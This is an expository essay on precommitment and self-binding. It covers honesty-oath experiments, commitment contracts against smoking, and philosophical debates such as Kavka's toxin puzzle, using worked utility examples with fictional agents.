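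The most effective oath, one of the plainest, committed people to honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". Only 18.5% of those who took it misreported. Swearing upon one's honour did no better than a simple declaration that one would be honest. Ten of the 21 oaths worked better than no oath, but none reliably worked better than the simple declaration once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The best of 21 results probably owes something to luck, and correcting for this lowered the top oath's estimated effect on the share of income declared from 8.5 to 7.4 percentage points. None of the groups asked to forecast the results, including the experts who had helped choose the oaths, picked the most effective one.

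The trial had no group that read the same sentences without committing to them, so it can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the reminder. This matters less for deciding whether to swear an oath than for explaining why oaths work. But if the reminder accounts for the whole effect, Ana could get the same benefit from a note on her fridge.

Zickfeld and colleagues also cite a review of 124 earlier effects, which put the average benefit of honesty pledges at 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results brought it as low as 0.14. The benefit was 0.13 in the experiments reported in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, and in one of them the oath made people more dishonest.

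### From group results to an agent's own probabilities

The table converts the results into probabilities of doing what the oath calls for. Each row compares everyone who was offered an oath with everyone who wasn't. The last column gives the rise as a share of the people who would otherwise have failed. The table includes an experiment from *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, in which future managers could send honest or dishonest messages.

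| Experiment | Without oath | With oath | Rise in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacquemet and colleagues, honest report, neutral wording | 65.8% | 69.6% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Jacquemet and colleagues, honest report, lies named as lies | 74.6% | 82.9% | 8.3 | 33% |
| Jacquemet and colleagues, full tax declaration | 25.4% | 50.0% | 24.6 | 33% |
| *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, honest message | 44% | 59% | 15 | 27% |
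| Vaz and Shogren, cooperation, simultaneous moves | 50.6% | 59.0% | 8.4 | 17% |
| Zickfeld and colleagues, full tax declaration, average of all oaths | 68.7% | 75.2% | 6.5 | 21% |

The increases vary widely, partly because the experiments left different amounts of room for improvement. Without an oath, three quarters of people cheated in the laboratory tax game, compared with under a third online. The two effects are closer when measured as the share of cheating the oath removed. An official-looking form and a person across the desk may also influence people more than a sentence on a screen.

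Suppose Dora is about to take part in the laboratory tax experiment. She assigns a utility of 100 to a full declaration and 0 to anything less, and she knows of nothing that sets her apart from the other participants. Her expected utility is 25.4 without the oath and 50 with it. Because chance decided who was offered the oath and nearly everyone accepted, she can treat almost all of the 24.6 difference as an effect of the oath.

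If she already knows she will receive the offer, though, signing lifts her only half a point above her baseline. Since 98% of people sign, her prior probability of signing is about 0.98. If refusers behave like people who never received an offer, her baseline is 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 25.4 = 49.5, compared with 50 if she signs.

With samples of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 41, rather than exactly 24.6. The much larger online trial is evidence that it is towards the lower end.

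None of these figures can safely be applied to Ana's course, because the people in these experiments had to be honest or cooperative within minutes of swearing, and it cost them only a little money. Ana has to keep turning up for months, even when she is tired. Even a short delay seems to weaken an oath's effect. In the trial by Zickfeld and colleagues, people who took an oath just before declaring their income declared 87.4% of it on average, 5.1 points more than people who took no oath. Those who took it earlier, before the sorting task, declared 85.0%, a gain of 2.7 points. The researchers consider the 2.4-point difference between the two oath groups too small to be important, but it is about half of the 5.1-point gain, and it arose within a single sitting. They leave open how long an oath's effect lasts.

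### A contract with money at stake

Evidence about acts months away comes from commitment contracts, in which people put up money that they lose if they fail. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one with a bank in the Philippines. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group of them a six-month savings account. Clients could pay in but not withdraw. At the end they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. The average client put in 550 pesos, about $11 or a fifth of a month's income.

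Only 11% of smokers accepted the offer, so selection bias is a much greater risk here than in the laboratory oath experiments. Giné and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. They criticise earlier experiments by Roger Paxton, which assigned smokers to groups at random but reintroduced selection bias by comparing only those who accepted a contract with the whole control group.

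At a surprise test after 12 months, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The control group's pass rate was between 8.9% and 14.7%, depending on how one counts people who refused the test or couldn't be found. The money had been returned or forfeited six months earlier, so nobody had a financial reason to pass.

A small average effect among everyone offered the contract could mean a large effect on the few who signed. At six months the offer had raised the pass rate by 3 points. If it did nothing for those who turned it down, dividing by the 11% who signed gives an effect on them of about 27 points. About 34% of signers quit, so roughly 7% would have quit anyway. That is no higher than the usual rate, so there is no sign that the contract mainly attracted people who were about to quit. It may even have attracted those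 who most doubted themselves. These figures are rough, however, because the same calculation at 12 months gives an effect of between 31 and 52 points, and the upper figure is hard to reconcile with a group in which only a third had quit.

Most clients also had weekly visits from a deposit collector, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the contract's effect came from the visits and how much from the money. Another group of smokers was offered cards with unpleasant pictures of what smoking does to the body. More than 99% accepted them, but the cards had no effect on quitting, so people's willingness to accept an aid does not show how well it works.

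### Do people know how likely they are to keep their word?

Two thirds of the smokers who signed the contract failed to quit. Giné and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, but that they may also have known the odds and wanted to make a serious attempt. The failure rate is consistent with both explanations. A client who put in 550 pesos and knew she had a 0.66 chance of failing would expect to lose 363 pesos. If the contract raised her chance of quitting by 27 percentage points, signing would still be worthwhile as long as she valued quitting at more than 363/0.27, or about 1,340 pesos. That is roughly half a month's income, and a smoker could easily value quitting that much.

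To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what probability people gave to success before they signed. Most experiments on self-control ask only for a single prediction. Coutts and Toussaert (2025) explain in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals* why this can mislead. Someone might predict the single amount of work she thinks most likely, even if she gives it a probability of only 0.4 and gives doing less a probability of 0.6. If she then does less, she looks naive, although she thought this more likely than not. They add that single predictions don't seem to predict who wants a commitment device.

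Coutts and Toussaert's own experiment, planned for 1,000 people, asks participants how much of a tedious computer task they want to do in a week's time, then asks again when the day comes. In the first session, most participants also divide 100% among ten possible amounts according to how likely they are to choose each. They can then pay a penny apiece to remove options from a menu that they may face a week later, or to add options to another. The researchers can thus check whether people pay to remove the choices they fear they will make. A comparison group skips the questions about probabilities, in case forecasting one's own behaviour changes it. Coutts and Toussaert had not posted any results when they last updated the trial's registration in September 2025.

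## Binding by removing options or adding penalties

An agent who doubts her own resolve can change the choice she will face later. Ana might give a friend 500 euros to keep if she drops out of her course. Staying home when she is tired in the sixth week then puts her money at risk, so she is more likely to go to class. Few people would deny that such a penalty can change the probability of a later act, and because it does so causally, causal and evidential decision theory both count the effect. People do dispute when such a step is worthwhile and whether a person may impose it on her later self.

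### Why anyone would want fewer options

More options are normally better. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster grants that most people would rather have a larger choice of jobs and marriage partners than a smaller one. Someone who discards an option must expect either to misuse it later or to get more from other people without it.

Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained how a person could foresee misusing an option. He considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives less weight to more distant pleasures. Suppose the consumer looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, it matters as much in March as in September. But if its weight depends on how far off it is, the weight grows as the date approaches. The plan that looked best in March may then look worse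 in September, even if everything has gone as he expected.

Strotz showed that a consumer will stick to his plans only if each further year of waiting reduces the weight he gives a pleasure by the same proportion. A pleasure t years away then has weight k^t, where k is fixed. In 1956 the consumer gives 1958 k times the weight of 1957, and in 1957 he still does, so he confirms his earlier decision. Strotz supposed that most of us are born with weights that fall steeply at first and more gently later, which would explain why people so often resolve to start saving next month. Economists call the resulting changes of mind dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) notes that it can also affect plans about risk, since people decide which risks they would accept tomorrow and then reconsider when tomorrow comes.

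### Six tomorrow or ten the day after

Suppose Eva can have 6 units of utility tomorrow or 10 the day after, and she halves the value of any reward that isn't yet due. Today she values them at 3 and 5, so she plans to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will count in full, while the 10 will still be a day away and count as 5, so she will take the 6 even though only the date will have changed.

An immediate penalty of more than 1 for taking the 6 prevents Eva from switching, because the 6 is then worth less than 5 to her. She never has to pay it. If the penalty were due a day later, she would halve that too, so it would have to be more than 2. Removing the 6 altogether also prevents the switch. Either step gives Eva something she now values at 5 instead of something she values at 3, so she would give up anything less than 2 today to arrange it.

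People pay for such arrangements. Strotz took his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used, and he believed people joined savings clubs with poor returns for a similar reason. He thought people should expect to regret these steps at some point, since someone who never wanted to back out would not need them.

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler complained that Strotz and other economists had discussed precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer later set out to explain switches like Eva's with preferences that stay consistent over time. In their approach, temptation itself lowers utility, so a person may want a cake out of the house even if she would have resisted it. In that case, removing the cake would raise her expected utility without changing the probability of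 any act.

### Forecasting the switch without preventing it

An agent who can't bind herself can still reject every plan she won't follow and choose the best of the rest. Strotz called this consistent planning, and it is also known as sophisticated choice. A naive agent plans as if she will want tomorrow what she wants today.

The difference shows if Eva can also have 4 today.

| Eva's approach | What she gets | Value to her today | Value without the halving |
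|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, expecting to wait for the 10 | 6 tomorrow | 3 | 6 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind herself | 4 today | 4 | 4 |
| Binding herself at no cost | 10 the day after | 5 | 10 |

If Eva is naive, she turns down the 4 because she expects something worth 5. If she is sophisticated, she knows that waiting will end with the 6, which is worth only 3 to her now, so she takes the 4. Binding would then gain her 1 instead of 2, because she has already made the best of her weakness, as Professor Procrastinate does when he declines the review. But to an observer who doesn't share her impatience, she is worse off for forecasting accurately, because she gets 4 instead of the 6 she would have got by being naive.

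Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, found that this reversal is general. They studied agents who multiply immediate costs or rewards by a factor b. In tasks where the agent bears costs to reach a goal, a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, while a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the task. In tasks where the agent collects rewards, a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small fraction of it. Removing even a small, well-chosen share of the available steps greatly reduces that worst-case loss.

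Removing the wrong option can leave an agent worse off. In an example that Kleinberg and his colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent has to finish a report on Thursday, Friday or Saturday. Suppose the costs are 1, 1.5 and 2.25 respectively, and she counts any immediate cost double. If she is naive, she puts the report off on Thursday (2 against 1.5) and again on Friday (3 against 2.25), and ends up with a cost of 2.25. If she is sophisticated, she foresees on Thursday that waiting means finishing on Saturday, and she writes the report at once because 2 is less than 2.25. If the Saturday option is removed, the sophisticated agent knows that waiting means finishing on Friday. She compares 2 with 1.5 and waits, so the earlier deadline makes her finish a day later, at a cost of 1.5 instead of 1.

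### When an imperfect commitment pays

Eva's penalty costs her nothing because it is certain to work. Ana might swear her oath, back it with the 500 euros, and still drop out. Compared with going on uncommitted, what she gains is

Gain = (keeping probability − probability without the oath) × benefit − (1 − keeping probability) × penalty − cost

Let finishing be worth 100 to Ana, losing the money cost her 50, and the embarrassment of swearing cost her 5. Her probability of finishing without the oath is 0.3. If her keeping probability is 0.8, the gain is 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 35. If it is 0.4, the gain is 0.1 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 − 5 = −25. The oath still makes her more likely to finish, but she would be better off without it. Setting the gain to zero gives the lowest keeping probability at which she should swear:

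Break-even keeping probability = (probability without the oath × benefit + penalty + cost) / (benefit + penalty)

For Ana this is 85/150, or about 0.57. With no money at stake it would be 0.35.

Raising the penalty makes failure rarer but more expensive. Suppose Ana doubles it, so that losing the money costs her 100. If her probability of keeping to the plan rises from 0.8 to 0.9, her gain goes up from 35 to 45. If it rises only to 0.82, her gain falls to 29. Penalties work best when people rarely have to pay them, but two thirds of the Philippine smokers failed.

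The probability of finishing without the oath has to be Ana's own. If she is one of the keen students and would finish with probability 0.6 anyway, an oath she would keep with probability 0.8 gains her only 5. Her prior probability of committing doesn't appear in the rule because it affects only the rise above her baseline.

### Keeping options open

Strotz tried to explain why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep more options for later. He gave no formula for this trade-off, but Eva's case can be extended to show it.

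Suppose she may learn tomorrow, before she chooses, that the 10 is no longer available. Without binding, she takes the 6 either way, which is worth 3 to her today. If she has removed the 6, she gets either the 10 or nothing. With a penalty of 2 for taking the 6, she still waits when the 10 is available. When it isn't, she can take the 6 and keep 4 after the penalty, which is worth 2 today.

| Arrangement | Value today if the chance of bad news is 0.1 | Value today if it is 0.5 |
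|---|---|---|
| No binding | 3 | 3 |
| The 6 removed | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A penalty of 2 for taking the 6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| One day's notice to take the 6 | 4.8 | 4 |

Removing the option is worse than doing nothing if the chance of bad news is above 0.4. A moderate penalty does better because Eva can still take the option by accepting the penalty. She could also arrange to waive the penalty in an emergency, but then she would have a reason tomorrow to claim an emergency.

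The last row uses compulsory delay, which the economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, regarded as the law's chief protection against impetuous decisions. If Eva has to give a day's notice, she can't have the 6 at once tomorrow, so she will value it at 3 and the 10 at 5, and wait. If the 10 is no longer available, she gives notice and gets the 6 a day late. She loses nothing by the delay in this example, because from today's point of view she halves the value of a reward on either day. The delay would be much worse for someone who needs money for a hospital bill tomorrow.

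### Binding oneself to move a rival

In the cases so far, binding changes only the behaviour of the person who binds herself. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that giving up options can also change what an opponent does. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself.

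In an example from Thomas Schelling, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows he would pay more, so she won't believe him if he just refuses to. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. If the seller understands this, and the house is worth less than $16,000 to her, her best choice is to accept $16,000.

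If the two would otherwise have settled on $18,000, the bet saves the buyer $2,000 and he never pays the forfeit. This works only if the seller knows about the bet. Otherwise the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Eva's penalty, by contrast, would work just as well in secret.

The seller may have bound herself too. Suppose she has sent a letter, which hasn't arrived yet, that commits her to taking no less than $19,000. Then there is no sale if the buyer has made his bet, but if he hasn't, he can still buy at $19,000 and gain $1,000. Let s be the probability that she has sent such a letter. The buyer's expected gain is $4,000 × (1 − s) if he bets and $2,000 × (1 − s) + $1,000 × s if he doesn't, so betting is better only if s is below two thirds.

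The seller can also pay the third party to release the buyer. In Schelling's example, she offers the third party a small sum and says that otherwise she will sell for $16,000 and he will collect nothing. He does better by taking her money, and the buyer is then no longer committed. Ana's deposit has a similar weakness, because a kind friend might give the 500 euros back.

An agent who makes a threat binds herself to do something she would prefer not to do. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour has no wish to strike, before or after the employer refuses. But it has reason to make a strike certain if he refuses, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Suppose an employer refuses with probability 0.6 if he thinks the union would strike only half the time, and with probability 0.1 if he is sure it would strike. Making the strike certain upon refusal,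 and convincing him of this, then lowers the overall probability of a strike from 0.3 to 0.1. According to Schelling, union officials may commit themselves in this way by stirring up their members until the officials would lose their own posts if they settled for less.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), an article in *International Politics*, argues that Schelling's approach leads him to misrepresent the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to illustrate it. It blames his reliance on microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. The criticism doesn't change the arithmetic in the house example, but it is a reason to doubt how often real opponents read each other's commitments as accurately as the seller does. Schelling admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately.

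### Which self to side with

Schelling had advised the American government on strategy, but by the mid-1970s he had broken with it and joined a committee on substance abuse. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine 2024) describes how he then applied the tactics of international conflict to people's struggles with their own habits. In his 1982 lectures, Schelling says people often act as if two selves took turns in command. A traveller who knows she will want to watch the late film asks for a hotel room without a television, and might pay extra for it.

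But if the two selves are like two people, one is imposing her will on the other. Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and thought comparing their satisfactions was as hard as comparing those of different people. Eva's penalty is worth 2 to her today, but tomorrow she will get something she then values at 5 when she could have had something she values at 6. Subtracting the loss of 1 from the gain of 2 assumes that today's units and tomorrow's are the same size, and her preferences don't guarantee that. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

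Schelling reports Elster's proposal to treat the self that plans ahead as the authentic one, on the basis that typically only one self plans and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. This suits Ulysses and most smokers, but a self that plans well can still have bad aims. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia who trained themselves to vomit after eating and now cannot stop, and few people would side with the self that planned the training.

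Strotz trusted people to judge between two dates when neither is close. In 1956, he thought, Mr. Smith can probably weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970 as well as anybody can, so he should be free to bind himself a couple of years in advance. Strotz worried more about commitments that bring pleasure now but require sacrifice later, as some debts do. Asking whether a commitment is made well in advance is a sensible test for savings plans, but someone far from a temptation may not appreciate how painful it will be to resist.

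Schelling's example of that problem is Captain Ahab in an early film of Moby Dick. Sailors hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life, and he begs them not to. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Later he wondered what his thanks would prove, since he would give them only after the burning was over. He still sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but he called this taking sides and did not claim to have weighed the pain against the life.

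According to Schelling, American law mostly doesn't help people bind themselves to their plans. A man can't legally authorise a weight-loss clinic to keep him there when he asks to leave. The recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who promises himself to stop smoking can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Enlisting in the army does bind a person, because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

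### Elster's doubts about the reach of the idea

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated precommitment as a way for imperfectly rational people to achieve indirectly what they can't achieve by willpower. He suggested that voters similarly protect themselves from their own impulses by adopting constitutions and independent central banks. His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an older version of this comparison from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who pointed out that even Persian kings could not repeal laws they had established.

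By then Elster had partly withdrawn the political version, because the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities, rather than themselves. This weakens the justification considerably, since Eva can at least say that the penalty serves a plan of her own, while voters born a century after a constitution never made the plan. A people with the power to adopt a constitution may also have the power to discard it, in which case nothing binds them. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, replies that both objections wrongly assume that people always control whether they are committed.

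Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is aimed at other people, from the non-strategic kind. He also examines the traditional claim that people precommit when calm to prevent decisions they would make in passion. Seneca gives an example that fits this claim: Julius Caesar captured letters written to his enemy Pompey and burned them so that he would not learn whom to be angry with. But passion can also lead a person to bind himself. One of Schelling's examples is a man who joins the army in a fit of patriotism after seeing an inspiring film, and his contract holds him as firmly as if he had thought about it for a year.

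## Binding by intention alone

Eva's penalty stops her from taking the 6 by making the 6 less attractive when the time comes. Many people expect to stick to a plan without penalties, simply by making up their minds. If they can, a person can make a later act more probable without changing any of her later options. Philosophers have mostly tested this idea on a case in which the person will have nothing to gain from the act when she has to perform it.

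### The toxin puzzle

The case comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows Fiona a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she does. If she wins the money, she will have it by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she may keep it even if she then changes her mind and doesn't drink.

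Suppose the million is worth 100 to Fiona and the illness would cost her 10. If k is the probability that she drinks after intending to, then

Expected utility of intending = 100 − 10k

This is at least 90 whatever k is, and not intending is worth 0, so intending is worth more. But Fiona can't choose k freely. She would like it to be 0, but if she plans not to drink the toxin, she doesn't intend to drink it. Kavka says that someone who plans to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow at most intends to intend.

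The contract also forbids Fiona from hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, signing her assets over to a political party she dislikes, having a hypnotist implant the intention, or arranging to forget the terms of the offer. She has no evidence that people who drink tend to get paid, because nobody has received the offer before.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which for Fiona run roughly as follows:

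1. By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and nothing she does then can change that.
2. She will therefore have no good reason to drink.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink, because it would hurt.
4. She knows all of this tonight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. Fiona therefore can't form the intention, and can't win the money.

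The premise about what people can intend rests on Kavka's view that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. Reasons therefore limit what a person can intend, much as evidence limits what she can believe. Fiona has every reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and she should not drink it in the afternoon. If intentions were instead commands that people give themselves, she could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin*, philosophers widely agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

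The weakest point in the argument is the inference that Fiona will have no good reason to drink because drinking won't bring her any money. People also act because of past events, as when they keep a promise because they made it. Perhaps Fiona could promise herself that she will drink. Kavka admits that this would help someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but he thinks such people are rare. Levy adds that such a promise creates no moral obligation. Fiona would have made it to serve her own interests, and by the afternoon they favour not drinking.

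A blog post, *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009), suggests treating the promise as what the psychiatrist George Ainslie called a private side bet. We could suppose that Fiona relies on her resolutions, and that breaking this one would weaken later ones, a loss to her of 15. She would then lose 10 by drinking but avoid losing 15, so she could intend to drink. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh similarly recommends that people come to care more about keeping their word than about their original goals, and rejects the complaint that this is bad faith. Both suggestions could win Fiona the money by giving her an ordinary reason to drink in the afternoon, but they leave open whether she could intend to drink without one.

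### Plans one is glad to have adopted

In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) says he thinks Fiona should drink. He agrees that she can't intend to do what she expects to be irrational, but denies that drinking would be irrational. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the acts it makes possible. Someone who always chooses what will be best from now on can't form the intention and gets 0, while someone prepared to carry out her plans can form it and gets 90. Gauthier concludes that the second way of deliberating is rational, and so is the drinking it leads to.

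Gauthier doesn't think people should carry out every plan. When the time comes, he has the agent compare how well her life will go if she keeps the commitment with how well it would have gone if she had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, she should choose the best act compatible with it. If keeping it is worse, the commitment was foolish and she may do whatever is now best. Fiona compares 90 with 0 and drinks. Someone who has offered $100 for an object she could have bought for $50 should still pay if it is worth more than $100 to her. But someone who promised to meet an acquaintance, forgetting she needed the time to prepare for an important interview, may break her promise.

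This test replaced a simpler one. Gauthier had earlier held that if it was rational to adopt a plan given what one knew then, it is rational to carry it out even after it has gone wrong. He had used this principle to defend nuclear deterrence. Parfit (2001) describes an awkward consequence. A man who had good reason to become someone who ignores threats would be rational to ignore one even when he knows that the person making it will respond by killing them both. On the revised view, he is free to give in once he has reason to think the disposition has made his life worse.

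The revision makes some useful promises impossible, as another of Gauthier's examples shows. A farmer wants her neighbour's help with the harvest and can offer to help him in return. Without his help, she gets 5. If he helps and she keeps her word, she gets 8 if she is lucky, which has probability 0.8, and 0 if she isn't. Her expected payoff from promising and keeping her word is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so she would like to promise. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word leaves her with 0 instead of 5, so under the revised test she need not keep it. The only promise she can sincerely make is therefore to help him if she is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if he helps her and she doesn't return it, and 9 if he never helps. Her conditional promise gives him an expected payoff of only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so he doesn't help.

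Gauthier answers that people can adopt policies. If the farmer expects ten such deals, keeping her word in all of them should bring her 64 in total, compared with 50 if she makes none. She can keep her word in an unlucky case because the policy as a whole still leaves her better off. No policy can cover what he calls an apocalyptic threat, because anyone who carried it out would lose more than they could ever have gained from the policy.

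Critics object that the benefits of an intention don't make the intended act rational. Levy argues that Gauthier hasn't ruled out that it can be rational to intend something irrational. In the afternoon Fiona can have 100 by not drinking or 90 by drinking, and her earlier good reason to intend to drink doesn't change those numbers.

Gauthier replies with a case in which his critics would approve of Fiona binding herself physically. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of her intention if she spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that released the toxin at eight in the morning. The million would be worth a bad night. Gauthier argues that making up her mind to drink must also be rational, since it would get her the million without the bad night. He adds that if his critics were right, a rational person would have to outwit her own rationality to get what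 she wants. A critic can grant all this and still deny that drinking is rational, because Fiona still has a choice in the morning if she isn't strapped to the couch.

A further difficulty for the revised test is that if learning that a threat has failed can release the person who made it, learning that the million is in the bank might also release Fiona. Gauthier says the cases differ because the failure shows that making the threat was a mistake, while the payment shows that Fiona's plan worked exactly as she hoped. That explains why he treats them differently, but it isn't clear why a plan's success should be a reason to carry out a last step that only makes her worse off.

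### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached the same verdict in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He rejects the sophisticated chooser's assumption that at each later point she will choose as if the problem had begun there. His resolute chooser picks the plan that is best as judged at the start and carries it out, and she counts her adopted plan as relevant to what she should do later. If Fiona is resolute, she forms the intention, gets the money, and then drinks.

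Levy notes that McClennen sees the toxin case as a coordination problem within one person. Eva's choice between 4 today, 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after is a simpler example. If she is sophisticated, she takes the 4 and has nothing to look forward to tomorrow. If she is resolute, she waits for the 10, which is worth 5 to her both today and tomorrow. Being resolute therefore leaves her better off on both days, without setting up a penalty or giving up an option.

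The trouble is that by tomorrow Eva will have turned down the 4, and she will be choosing between a reward she values at 5 and one she values at 6. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) raises the worry that this kind of resolution gives too little weight to a person's agency when she acts, as though she were a machine locked into a plan. A defender of McClennen can reply that Eva is free to take the 6 and would do so if something unexpected happened. And if she were the kind of person who would take it even when nothing unexpected happened, she would have foreseen that and taken the 4, so she would never have had the chance to take the 6.

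This reply works only because of the option worth 4. If Eva's only options are 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after, then without a plan she takes the 6. Tomorrow she will prefer taking the 6 to waiting, so the plan no longer makes her better off on both days. Waiting also fails Gauthier's test if she applies it with tomorrow's values, because waiting is then worth only 5. His 1994 paper sets aside cases in which people's values change. Ordinary temptation is such a case, so his defence of drinking the toxin doesn't automatically extend to keeping a resolution.

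In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises both philosophers' accounts of how rationally forming an intention is connected to rationally acting on it. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, he points out that if someone like Fiona could form the intention and drink with no reason to do so, a common philosophical definition of an intentional act, as one done for a reason, would be false.

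### Looking back from the end of the plan

Michael Bratman agrees that plans should limit what people reconsider, but he doesn't think Fiona should drink. People have little time to think and need to coordinate with others, so they are better off if they don't keep reopening settled questions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman uses the benefits of this habit to justify leaving a question closed only when the person doesn't stop to deliberate about whether to reopen it. He limits the argument this way to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better.

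But Fiona will certainly think about what she is doing before she drinks. Bratman proposed a no-regret condition for such cases in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, divides it into two requirements. A person who forms an intention must expect that she won't regret carrying it out, and that she will regret not carrying it out. Fiona fails both, since she would regret drinking the toxin and be glad if she hadn't.

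Eva meets the condition, even if her only options are the 6 and the 10. Once both dates have passed, she no longer has any reason to halve either reward, so she will be glad if she waited for the 10 and sorry if she took the 6. Under the condition, then, Eva should resist temptation and Fiona should not drink. Most people would agree with both verdicts, but neither Gauthier nor McClennen can accept both.

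But tomorrow's Eva might ask why she should care how she will feel the day after. If her present preferences can't decide the matter, her future regrets don't seem able to either. A planning theorist can answer that Eva is one person carrying out an activity that takes several days, so her view of it at the end counts for more than a preference that lasts an afternoon. Hinchman notes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that Bratman later based the condition on a broader account of what gives an attitude the authority to speak for the agent.

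Hinchman also has a counterexample. Suppose Fiona has to give an important lecture tomorrow. If she thinks about the toxin again, she will lose preparation time, which would be a loss of 15 for her. Drinking would be a loss of 10 and wouldn't make her ill until after the lecture. She expects to be glad if she drinks without reconsidering, and sorry if she reconsiders and doesn't drink. She therefore meets both requirements, but Hinchman argues that she can't form the intention, because all the benefit comes from not reconsidering rather than from drinking. The benefit is like a second prize, offered by another billionaire, for still having the intention in the afternoon.

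He had previously thought that Fiona could form the intention in this version, but he changed his mind. On his account, someone who intends to do something claims that her later self can reasonably trust the intention and act on it. Fiona can't make that claim, because she has formed the intention to get a payment and not because of any reason to drink. A defender of the no-regret condition could amend it to count only regrets about the intended act, not regrets about having reconsidered. Fiona would then fail the condition again, and Eva would still pass.

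### Leaving the question closed

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand desires they expect to have later, and weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily. Temptation often affects people's judgement as well as their desires. An ex-smoker at a party may come to believe that one cigarette would do no harm, and if she reconsiders her resolution then, she will probably decide to smoke. It is therefore reasonable for her to have a habit of not reconsidering. If she refuses the cigarette out of this habit, she acts rationally, even though she would have smoked if she had reconsidered.

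This gives Fiona no reason to drink. Nothing will impair her judgement in the afternoon, and in the original case she loses nothing by reconsidering. Someone with sensible habits would reconsider, see that she has the money, and pour the toxin away. Since Fiona can predict this at midnight, she can't form the intention to drink.

Many people will find it odd that a person can be rational only as long as she doesn't think too hard. Hinchman, who criticises both Holton and Bratman in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why the agent's point of view when she acts shouldn't settle what is rational for her then. Holton can answer that the ex-smoker had good reason, before the party, to distrust the judgement she would make there. She can also remember her resolution and her reasons for it, and feel how much she wants the cigarette, without reconsidering whether to smoke.

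The lecture case shows that someone can reasonably expect not to reconsider and still be unable to form an intention. The case does little to weaken Holton's view of resolutions, because the ex-smoker has excellent reasons not to smoke and could see them clearly when she made the resolution.

### Whether a decision can be a reason

These philosophers disagree partly about what a decision contributes to the act that follows it. Verbeek distinguishes causal self-commitment, in which a person arranges things so that she will act as planned, from rational self-commitment, in which her decision helps to justify the act. Elster, who describes devices for removing options, recognises only the causal kind. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro treats the decision itself as such a device. In his view, a person who has genuinely decided to go home no longer has the option of going to the bar.

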